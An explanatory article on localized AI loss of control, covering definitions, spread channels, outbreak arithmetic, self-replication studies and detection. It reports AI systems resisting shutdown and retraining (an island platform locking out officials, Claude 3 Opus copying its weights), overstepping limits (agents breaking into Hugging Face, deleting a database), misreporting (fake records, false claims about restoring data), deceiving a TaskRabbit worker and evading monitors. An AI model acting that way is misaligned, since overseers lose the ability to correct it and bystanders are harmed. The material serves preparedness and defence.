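# Localized loss of control of AI: containing it within one firm, sector or country

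## What it means to lose control of AI in one place

In AI safety, loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, constrain or stop it in time to prevent consequential actions. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the prospect in the early decades of computing, and much of the later writing asks whether humanity as a whole could lose control. A localized loss of control happens inside one firm, infrastructure sector or country while people elsewhere still control their own systems.

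A local loss of control has a boundary that it has not crossed. The boundary may be technical (a network gateway), organisational (the edge of a company) or national (a country's border). People outside it still have working computers, electricity, money and legal authority, which they can use to keep the loss from spreading or growing. These measures count as containment even if nobody has yet removed the AI system.

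### Three definitions and the question of recovery

Researchers and officials disagree about what counts as a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, defines it more broadly as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines it as a system diverging so far from its authorised limits that the operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert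 undesired and unintended outcomes".

The three definitions treat recovery differently. If engineers regain control of a system in an afternoon at little cost, the event falls outside the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU Code contains no such test. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), points out that the Code, read literally, already covers everyday failures, such as a coding system deleting a production database despite an instruction to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code also classes loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the EU market. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention reversal but apply it to outcomes, so their wording leaves open whether an operator has lost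 control if they stop a system after it has published private records.

The 2025 edition of the international report used a different phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", which also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Stix and colleagues observed that this phrase left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but very hard, which the report's 2026 wording does cover. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, look at whether human oversight failed to constrain the system, with potentially catastrophic results, and leave recovery out.

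During an incident, asking whether the responsible people can still act in time is a more useful test of control than asking whether recovery is possible. Nobody knows in the first hours how hard recovery will be, so that is better measured afterwards.

The word "anyone" also causes a problem. If a firm can no longer stop its own agents but the electricity company can still cut the power, someone retains a form of control, so on a strict reading no localized loss would ever qualify. The think tank's wording, which refers to the operator, fits the local case better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supports that choice. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a hospital's staff can lose control of an AI system that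 the health ministry still controls.

### Severity and persistence

Responders need finer distinctions than whether an event counts as loss of control, and Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. They reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees.

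The degrees of loss of control differ in severity and persistence. Severity is the number of people an event affects and how badly it affects them. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already started. Repairing damage that has already occurred does not count as interruption.

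To place proposed scenarios on these axes, the Apollo team reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate economic cost, which the team used as a stand-in for both axes. The team converted each cost to a score from 0 to 100 using 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion). Bounded loss starts at about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. That is the inflation-adjusted threshold at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Eight of the 12 scenarios were in the bounded range, the other four described extinction, and none fell below the threshold.

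Stix and colleagues accept that severity and persistence can differ, but they derive both scores from a single cost estimate, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their chart. The chart therefore cannot show a trading failure that destroys billions in ten minutes and then ends, or a nearly harmless program that nobody manages to delete, even though these two local cases call for quite different containment.

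The other feature is the threshold, which reflects what the United States as a whole would notice. A loss of 100 million dollars scores 54 and counts as a deviation, although it would bankrupt many companies. For a country with a yearly output of 5 billion dollars, a loss of 1 billion would be a national disaster but would still fall below the threshold. The three degrees work well for comparing global dangers but need rescaling for the firm or state that suffers the loss.

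### Scope, and what crosses the boundary

Neither axis shows where the harm falls. A faulty update to a popular assistant could misfile a few emails in every country, which would be worldwide in scope but trivial in severity. A failure of one region's water treatment could kill thousands of people without causing harm outside that region. Scope can also be measured by organisation or by geography, and a loss of control within one company that has offices in thirty countries can be local by the first measure and global by the second.

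Stix and colleagues mention localized loss of control only in passing. Their example of a bounded loss is an AI system that escalates a military conflict whose devastation stays within a geographical area. They also note that events in one nation, or a handful, could set off a strict loss that then spreads to every nation.

What people outside can do depends largely on outside supplies, meaning whatever the uncontrolled systems need from beyond the boundary. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, names five kinds of infrastructure on which an advanced AI system depends:

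- data centres, which run the model
- networks, which carry its instructions and any copies of it
- power generation and distribution
- production, which makes chips and replacement parts
- autonomous robots, which let it act physically without human hands

In his account, a system needs all five to function at global scale, but some of them can be enough for it to survive at local or regional scale. A local system has fewer dependencies that people could attack to contain it, and a data centre with its own generators may keep running after outsiders disconnect it.

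Money and human labour also belong on the list. A system without robots needs people to replace a failed disk, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count recruiting human helpers as a sign of unauthorised resource acquisition. Supplies also differ in how quickly their loss affects a system. Losing network access has an immediate effect, whereas a ban on chip exports does little to a data centre already full of working chips.

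### A firm, a power grid and a country

Three invented cases, one at each scale, make these terms concrete.

**The software firm.** A company of 300 people uses several hundred AI agents to write and test its code. These agents are systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. One group of agents has copied the company's access keys and opened accounts with a cloud provider. The engineers can see what these agents are doing but cannot stop them, because whenever the engineers delete them, new copies start on the rented machines and get back into the company's servers.

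**The regional grid.** Power plants, battery owners and large factories in one region use AI agents from different suppliers to trade electricity and switch equipment on and off. On a cold evening the agents start reacting to one another within seconds, which makes prices and power flows swing. The operators switch off one supplier's agents, but the swings get worse because the remaining agents had adjusted to the ones that were switched off. Few people in the control room have ever balanced the grid by hand.

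A hypothetical island state of 600,000 people handles customs, tax, welfare payments and police dispatch through one AI platform in its own data centre. Over six years, its ministries have shed the staff who knew the old procedures. After a run of unexplained payments, the finance minister orders the platform suspended. The platform cancels the logins of the officials who try to carry out the order and keeps issuing payments and orders in the government's name.

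| Case | Who still has control | What the boundary consists of | Outside supplies that cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | The cloud provider, the bank, customers and other firms | Network gateways, access keys that outsiders accept, contracts | Rented computing, network access, electricity, money, freelance labour |
| Regional grid | Neighbouring grid operators, telephone companies, the national government | Power lines with switches at each end, gateways to the control network, market rules | Imported electricity, fuel, network access, software in suppliers' data centres |
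| Island state | Other governments, foreign banks, cable operators, the platform's foreign supplier | Sea cables and satellite links, ports, payment connections, legal sovereignty | Chips and spare parts, fuel, network access, foreign currency, visiting technicians |

The software firm owns very little of what its agents depend on, so outsiders can cut most of it off within hours and few bystanders suffer. The regional grid is harder to isolate, because the electricity that crosses its boundary powers hospitals as well as computers, and disconnection could worsen the failure. The island state's boundary is partly legal. Foreign companies may be free to withhold their own services, but a foreign government needs legal grounds to send engineers into the data centre.

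### Adversarial and accidental loss

In the software firm, the AI system works against attempts to regain control, which Gruetzemacher calls adversarial loss of control. The loss in the regional grid is accidental. It arises from speed and from the interaction between systems, without any system opposing anyone. He lists two other accidental forms: people may depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to do without it, or many agents may compete in an unplanned way that drains a shared resource, such as energy or financial liquidity, before anyone can intervene.

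Other writers make similar distinctions but define them slightly differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss, in which systems undermine human control, from passive loss through over-reliance, and its chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. The regional grid fits neither category well, since its operators did not become passive and no agent undermined them. Chin and colleagues' account fits the grid better, because they argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI system gains any.

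Accidental and adversarial losses of control need different responses, because an accidental failure tends to end when somebody breaks the connection that drives it, while an adversary adapts. For accidental losses, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are preset halts that trigger automatically at a threshold and can be reset quickly. For adversarial losses, he recommends a series of escalating steps, each of which officials authorise and hold until they have verified that the threat is gone. The two also differ politically, since governments could install circuit breakers now at fairly low cost, as stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have similar devices, whereas the heavier steps need national-security authority.

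Mistaking an accident for an attack does harm, and so does the reverse, though not equally. If the grid's operators treat an accidental failure as an attack, they may keep a region dark for days while they search for a nonexistent attacker. If the software firm treats its agents as a malfunction and reconnects after a restart, any surviving copy regains its resources, and the engineers have also revealed how they respond. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing an adversarial system returns everyone roughly to where they began.

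Responders will often have to choose before they know whether the loss of control is accidental or involves an adversary. The tangled behaviour of many systems can look like hostile strategy when it is not. In the island state, control was first lost by accident, through years of dependence, and the platform resisted only when a minister tried to suspend it. In such mixed cases it is safer at first to assume that an adversary is present, at least until the harm that isolation does to the people inside the boundary becomes the larger danger.

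### The record so far

As of early October 2026, there is no public record of AI systems escaping human direction across a whole sector or country. The closest events concern single firms, most notably the July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI attacked another company's systems. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the relevant capabilities were below the level that would enable loss of control. That judgement predates the July incident and covers only the severe scenarios in the report's definition of loss of control, so it is of little use for judging smaller, local losses.

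Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in the same month that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist, although researchers had seen all seven of their warning signs, including deception and self-preservation, in experiments or in deployed products. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight that has already begun. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to complete loss of control and the second to the process leading to it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a paper from October, is more sceptical. It finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommends that regulators monitor the capabilities that could enable them.

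Most of the evidence about sectors and countries comes from analogies with power grids that split to stop a blackout, exchanges that halt trading, and states that close their borders or networks. The grid and market precedents fit accidental losses of control fairly well, because nothing in them worked against the operators. Computer security is a closer match for adversarial losses, since its practitioners deal with intruders who hide and return, though so far those intruders have mostly been people using software tools.

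## How a local loss of control spreads beyond its origin

Computer security also has the best-documented cases of a failure that began in one place and crossed a boundary. In some, a harmful program copied itself onto new machines. In others, nothing moved, but people elsewhere suffered because they relied on something that had stopped working. This difference also matters for AI. If agents at the software firm described earlier log in to a customer's servers, the agents have spread. If the firm shuts down its own machines and the customer then cannot pay its staff, only the damage has spread.

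A measure that stops an intrusion from spreading can worsen the disruption to organizations that depend on the affected systems. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a company that processes payments between American hospitals and insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected the company's systems to keep the intruders from getting further, which also stopped the payments. In an American Hospital Association survey the next month, 94% of hospitals reported financial harm from the attack.

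An AI system, or the damage it does, can leave its origin by seven channels:

| Channel | How the AI system itself can cross | How damage can cross alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials and trusted network links | It logs in to a partner's machines | The partner loses a service that ran over the link |
| Shared software and suppliers | A supplier's update installs it at customers | The supplier stops serving its customers |
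| The same model at many customers | It has no need to cross, because it already runs there | One fault appears everywhere at once |
| Copied model weights | A full copy runs on rented or stolen computers | Owners lose the use of stolen computers |
| Money and supply chains | It buys computing time and labour | Payments, orders and deliveries fail |
| People | Somebody hands over a password or starts a copy | Somebody acts on a false instruction |
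| Files, training data and successor models | A later model picks up the behaviour | Corrupted records and code stay in use |

### Keys, suppliers and NotPetya

A company that wants two services to exchange data gives one of them an access key to the other, which then accepts any request that carries the key, even if a thief or an uncontrolled agent sent it. In August 2025 intruders stole keys of this kind from Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams that many companies had connected to their customer databases. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft exposed more than 700 organisations. Salesloft, which owned Drift, and Salesforce, which ran the databases, then revoked every Drift key at once.

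Outsiders can therefore close this channel without help from the place where control has failed, if they know which keys they accept from it. They will have less to revoke if the AI system has only the permissions its task requires, as Stix and colleagues recommend, and if its keys expire within hours.

A loss of control can spread more widely through software suppliers, because customers expect their updates and let them through. The standard example is NotPetya, a destructive program that the US and British governments attribute to the Russian military. Attackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use to file taxes. On 27 June 2017 they used it to place NotPetya on customers' computers. The program displayed a ransom demand, but it had scrambled each machine's data beyond repair, so paying could not recover it.

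NotPetya spread from the first machine in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, which let it enter any computer without the patch. It also collected passwords from the infected machine's memory and used them, with ordinary Windows administration tools, to log in to other computers. A single unpatched computer that held an administrator's password could therefore expose a network of fully patched ones.

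NotPetya spread through private networks, not by searching the open internet for victims, and it left Ukraine through the networks of multinational firms. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Odessa office, at the request of a finance executive there. The infection disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals and forced the company to rebuild its network. Maersk put its loss at up to $300 million. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that had encountered the program and found infections in 64 other countries. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg an estimate of $10 billion for the total damage.

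Both kinds of spread occurred at the ports. The program reached Maersk's computers, and lorry drivers queued outside terminals that could not process their cargo, although no software had touched their lorries. Two measures would have limited the spread between computers. Segmentation would have kept the accounting program on a machine with no route to the rest of the company, and if administrators had never logged in to ordinary computers, they would have left no powerful passwords there. An air gap, meaning no connection at all, goes further. None of these measures would have helped the drivers, who needed another port.

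### One model at many customers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to customers of its Windows software. The file made the program try to read a twenty-first input value when only twenty existed, which crashed the computers, in many cases each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices had failed by then, fewer than 1% of all Windows devices. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

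Each machine received the same file from the same source, not from another machine, so disconnecting an affected airline from an unaffected bank would not have protected the bank. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses the outage to show how one firm's error can spread through its customers and other links and cause widespread disruption.

Thousands of firms may run the same general-purpose model from one developer, so one fault can affect many of them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then flattered users excessively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The harm was mild, but the change reached users everywhere without any copying. A more serious fault, such as a tendency to ignore stop commands in a rare situation, might stay hidden until that situation arose, and then appear in several firms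 within the same week. Investigators could easily mistake this for an outbreak and spend days looking for a link between the firms.

Delaying updates and using a variety of models closes this channel. A developer can send a new version to a small share of customers first and wait before sending it to the rest. Customers can stay on a version they have tested, and a hospital or grid operator can keep a second supplier whose model has a different origin. Once the fault has appeared, the quickest remedy is for the developer to withdraw the version for everyone. That works only while the developer still controls its own systems and customers do not have the model on their own machines.

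### Copied weights, and the money to run them

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the model, and the original owner cannot switch that copy off. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to selected researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not recall them.

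In that case people made the copies. If an AI system copied out its own weights, the same problem would arise, but there would be nobody outside to arrest or sue. A developer can make this harder by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. That limit doesn't help if the developer publishes the weights, because an uncontrolled system can download them. The system can also install a different model from the one it runs on, so responders who search only for copies of the original weights may miss its agents.

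Once copies of an AI run on rented machines, the cloud provider has to stop them. Jackson points out that this is difficult because data centres run work for many tenants at once, and operators struggle to pick out one tenant's misbehaving AI. An operator who can't stop only that tenant must either tolerate the copies or disconnect other tenants in the same data centre, such as hospitals and banks. Before an incident happens, providers therefore need to have a way to find and stop a single tenant.

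Running copies also costs money, and most of the outside supplies that an AI system needs are for sale. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining uses computing time to earn money, which can buy more computing time. Banks can break this loop by freezing accounts, and cloud providers can break it by checking who rents their machines and why a new customer's use has jumped.

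An accidental loss of control can spread through mistaken purchases. Jackson gives the example of a purchasing agent that orders thousands of a part when the firm wanted one. A supplier that starts filling the orders may run short for its other customers, who have no connection to the agent. Sellers can protect themselves by limiting how many orders they accept per hour from any one buyer. This works whether the buyer's agent is hostile or faulty.

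### People, files and successor models

A barrier that blocks programs can still let an AI send requests to people outside it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, evaluators tested whether it could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. The test shows that a short lie can work on a stranger. It gives much less evidence about whether the model could have arranged the job alone, because researchers guided it towards the site and operated the site on its behalf.

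Deception has since been found in other tests. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had observed deceptive behaviour and harmful activity by models from both companies. People can also open the boundary without any deception. Jackson cites a news report of people who caused security breaches by following an AI tool's directions.

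Stix and colleagues expect future systems to manipulate poorly informed users into granting them extra permissions. Requiring two people to approve any new permission makes this harder, as does confirming unusual instructions through a telephone number already on file. Neither measure covers people outside the organisation. A firm that has lost control of its agents should therefore warn customers, contractors and banks early, even though this is embarrassing, because they will otherwise keep trusting messages from its accounts.

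Files are the slowest channel and the easiest to overlook. An agent can leave instructions in a shared document or a piece of code, and another agent that reads them later may carry them out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a prompt copied itself from one AI application to the next through the stored documents that the applications consulted. The text alone was enough to reproduce the behaviour, without any model being copied.

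A model's behaviour can also spread to later models through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait, even after they had filtered out lists with apparent references to it. The effect largely vanished when the two models came from different base models. Responders who have lost control of a model therefore cannot rely on reading through its output to catch such traits before using it to train another model with the same base.

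The safer course is to quarantine everything the uncontrolled system wrote after its first unauthorised action, and to train successors only on material from before then. The longer a firm takes to detect the loss of control, the more it has to quarantine. A firm that notices after two days has two days of files to check, while a firm that takes six months may already have trained its next model on the system's output.

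### The simplest model of spread

Epidemiologists use a short calculation for outbreaks of disease that also suits a program that copies itself between sites. Suppose that each compromised site compromises R others, on average, before somebody cleans it. One site leads to R sites in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1 the rounds shrink, the outbreak always dies out, and the mean total number of sites, including the first, is

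1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If each infected site infects R others on average, the mean outbreak is 5 sites at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95, so small changes in R matter a great deal near 1. Outbreak sizes also vary widely around the mean. If the number of onward infections from each site follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption when many independent chances each have a low probability, 45% of outbreaks at R = 0.8 never leave the first site. The standard deviation of outbreak size is 10 sites, twice the mean, so an outbreak of 20 or 30 sites need not mean that R has risen above 1.

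Above R = 1 an outbreak can grow without limit, although it may still die out by luck in the first rounds. Let q be the probability that an outbreak from one site dies out. That happens only if every line of infection that the first site starts also dies out, which for Poisson spread gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

At R = 1.5 the solution is about 0.42, so about four in ten escapes would die out by themselves even though the system is capable of spreading. A firm that has seen one escape die out has therefore learned little about whether the next one will. If a supplier's update places an uncontrolled agent at ten customers, and each escape spreads or dies out independently, the probability that all ten die out is 0.42^10, or about 0.0002.

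If each compromised site would otherwise compromise R others, blocking a share p of transmissions reduces that number to R(1 − p). To stop growth, responders have to bring it below 1, which means blocking a share greater than 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, they have to block more than two thirds of transmissions across all channels. If half of the spread runs through stolen keys and half through people, a perfect defence of the keys only lowers R from 3 to 1.5.

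Faster discovery also lowers R. If a compromised site compromises one other every five days, and its owners take ten days to find and clean it, R is 2. If they take four days, R drops to 0.8 with no other improvement in security. Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's estimate that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

### Where the calculation fails

The calculation treats all sites as alike, but some are suppliers that can infect many others. If 19 sites in 20 infect nobody and the twentieth infects 30, the average R is still 1.5, but an escape seeded at one random site now dies out with a probability of about 0.97, and ten such escapes all die out with a probability of 0.74. Most escapes therefore die out, while a few grow very large. This partly helps defenders, because protecting the one site in 20 does far more than spreading the same effort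 evenly.

An adversarial system would look for the supplier rather than pick its sites at random. The agents that left an OpenAI test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in search of the test's answers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). An AI system can also change its method when responders close a route, so an R of 0.8 measured over the past week may not hold for the next. The calculation treats an outbreak with no new infections as over, but an adversary could leave dormant copies and start spreading again later.

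For accidental losses, the calculation errs in the other direction, by understating how far the harm spreads. The CrowdStrike fault did not copy itself, so its R was zero, yet it reached 8.5 million machines. The agents in the earlier regional grid example do not copy themselves either, but the harm they do spreads through the power lines at a rate that depends on loads and switches. In these cases it is more useful to estimate how many outsiders depend on the failing site and how long they can manage without it.

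An outbreak also runs out of targets. At R = 3 in a sector of 40 firms, it will slow after about the first dozen, because many attempts will hit firms it already controls. A self-copying AI system may have even fewer targets, since a large model can run only on scarce and expensive computers.

### How well AI systems can copy and sustain themselves

R for an AI system would depend on whether it can find computers, install a working copy and keep it running while people try to remove it. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on these component skills and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although all were improving quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that models from the third quarter of 2025 were better at obtaining computing power and money than at copying themselves onto the computers and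 keeping their access. Success on AISI's simplified replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published results for the whole sequence, in which models had to break into a server and leave a working AI system there.

| Model | Released | Success, excluding refusals | What it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
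| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | An open-weight model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | An open-weight model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | An open-weight model |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | An open-weight model |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 33% | Itself |

The Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers and could not copy themselves, so the steep rise in their rows measures skill at breaking in and installing something else. The last row is more direct evidence of self-replication. In a separate demonstration, the small model in that row started from one instruction and spread to three further machines in different countries in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next.

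A larger open-weight model in the same study succeeded in 19% of its first-round attempts, and its copies in 9% and 6% of theirs. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 suitable servers to produce one successor on average (R = 1), compared with three at 33%. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers, which must have powerful graphics processors and a weakness the model can exploit. They did not test that step.

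The test servers were also easy to break into, each with a single deliberate weakness and no layered defences. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that moving 100 gigabytes for every new host would give the system away in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues reply in effect that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Both can be right, since an ordinary manufacturer would notice such traffic, while an AI developer, where a localized loss of control is quite likely to begin, might take it for normal work.

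Smaller models weaken the argument about noise. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 12 October 2026) looked at household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, and found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests. The researchers had removed some security steps from these tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

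This kind of spread would be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days. If the doubling time were three days, one copy would need about nine weeks to reach two million devices. That was the peak size of the criminal network of hijacked devices on which the researchers based their estimate. Defenders would have time to act, but no single switch would stop the copies, and owners seldom update or even look at the devices. Zhou and Freeman call the estimate rough because it rests on one past network and one type of device. Varun Chandrasekaran, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told the AFP news agency that the work matched similar recent findings but had not been independently verified. He considers criminals who use AI the larger present danger.

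A system that can copy itself may never try to. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but they also list experiments that produced attempts under particular conditions. In one, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, against 0.5% without that training. The copying in Palisade's own study followed an explicit instruction. The results therefore best support a scenario in which a person deliberately releases a self-copying agent, and the next best supported is one in which an agent copies itself as a step towards some other task.

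*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative, its lowest category. The two replication studies it covers gave conflicting results, and the systems it assesses date from mid-2025 or earlier, before the rise in Palisade's figures. It also warns that researchers may never be able to gather fully realistic evidence on the most dangerous abilities without creating the danger. Keeping a copy running for weeks against determined defenders is still the least proven step. An AI system outside its boundary therefore probably has few copies at first, and responders would benefit greatly from removing them quickly.

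### When a loss stays bounded by default

Jackson observes that damaging AI incidents so far have had modest costs and have largely affected the people or organisations that caused them. So most losses have stayed local, often without anybody isolating a firm or a network from outside. Five conditions make that outcome likely:

- The AI system cannot run elsewhere, because it needs rare hardware or has no access to a usable set of weights.
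- Its keys and accounts do not work outside the boundary, or they expire before it can use them.
- The fault comes from something local, such as a firm's own settings or data, and other users of the same model do not share it.
- Outsiders can manage without the failing site for as long as the repair takes.
- Nobody outside has a reason to carry the system out, as a thief who wants its weights would.

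The first two conditions keep the system in, and the fourth limits the damage. A loss of control can meet some of these conditions and still spread past the boundary because another is missing. Jackson, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, stresses how tightly modern systems depend on one another, with little slack for noticing an error before it reaches the next system. Competition tends to remove slack, since spare stock and staff cost money even in years without an accident. A firm's precautions may also do little good if a less careful partner holds a working key to its network, which gives the firm less reason to pay for them.

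The software firm fails the second condition from the start, because its agents hold keys that a cloud provider accepts. The regional grid meets the first two, since its agents cannot copy themselves, but its failure affects neighbouring regions that import its electricity within seconds. The island state comes closest to being bounded by default, because its platform runs in one data centre and few foreigners depend on its welfare payments. However, the platform comes from a foreign supplier. If it also handles customs in four other countries, the fault that led it to cancel officials' logins may exist in all of them, even though nothing has spread to them from the island.

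## Recognising a loss of control and deciding who acts

The four other countries that use the same platform as the island can check their own copies only after somebody on the island recognises what has happened. Until then, the fault can spread or do more damage. Responders have to notice the problem, verify it, find its extent, classify it and get an authorised person to act. Each step has a typical error and a sign that reveals that error.

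| Step | Typical error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Staff explain away each odd event separately | The same account or access key turns up in several unrelated complaints |
| Verify | Staff trust the system's own account, or a screen that confirms it has stopped | Actions continue after the stop order |
| Find the extent | The search ends at the first affected machine | Activity resumes from a machine that staff thought was clean, or an outsider reports an intrusion |
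| Classify | Staff settle on an accident or an adversary too early | A supposed accident finds a new route each time they close one, or a supposed attack ends as soon as they break one connection |
| Authorise | The person who sees the danger cannot act, and the person who can act waits for certainty | Deciding and acting would take longer than the time left |

Checks on whether an AI system is under control easily go wrong when the evidence comes from that system. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, describes a hypothetical operator who withdraws an AI system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent that does part of the system's work keeps changing shipments through another service. The operator could discover this from the records of the services that grant permissions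 and carry out the changes, if the AI system cannot edit those records.

If those records are missing or unreliable, control is unverified. The article recommends cutting the system's permissions in that case, rather than letting it keep running because nobody can prove a danger. That is sound where a mistake could kill people. In an office where logs go missing every week for ordinary reasons, staff will follow the rule only if they can restore the permissions within minutes.

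Firms are often late to check how far a loss of control extends. After OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude had reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three organisations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on fifteen computers whose owners had no connection to the test. OpenAI's staff had reportedly seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

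Authorising a response is quickest when the people who see the problem also control the machines. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. In the regional grid, the agents' suppliers, the grid operator and the regulator would each hold part of the authority to act, while prices swing within seconds.

### Indications and warning

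During the Cold War, intelligence analysts tried to recognise a coming attack by listing the things an enemy would probably do first, such as moving troops or building up equipment, and watching for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method, known as indications and warning, to AI. An indicator is a behaviour that people decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred.

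The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal) and drift in a model's behaviour. Ordinary monitoring can pick up traces of some of these. Unauthorised resource acquisition may show up as unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permissions. Scheming may show up as gaps in a model's written reasoning or invented explanations for what it did.

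One cited indication of a loss of control is a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database. It also created more than 4,000 fake user records that could pass the validation checks, and wrongly told staff that they could not restore the data. Anyone relying on those checks would have missed the deletion.

The think tank also grades the danger from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there are no indications anywhere, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments, and level 4 widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and harm is widespread.

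In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at level 2. That looks low by the institute's own criteria, under which two or more indicators in the same system appear to be enough for level 3. The institute found three in one AISI case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and some of the developers' safeguards were off, which may justify the lower level.

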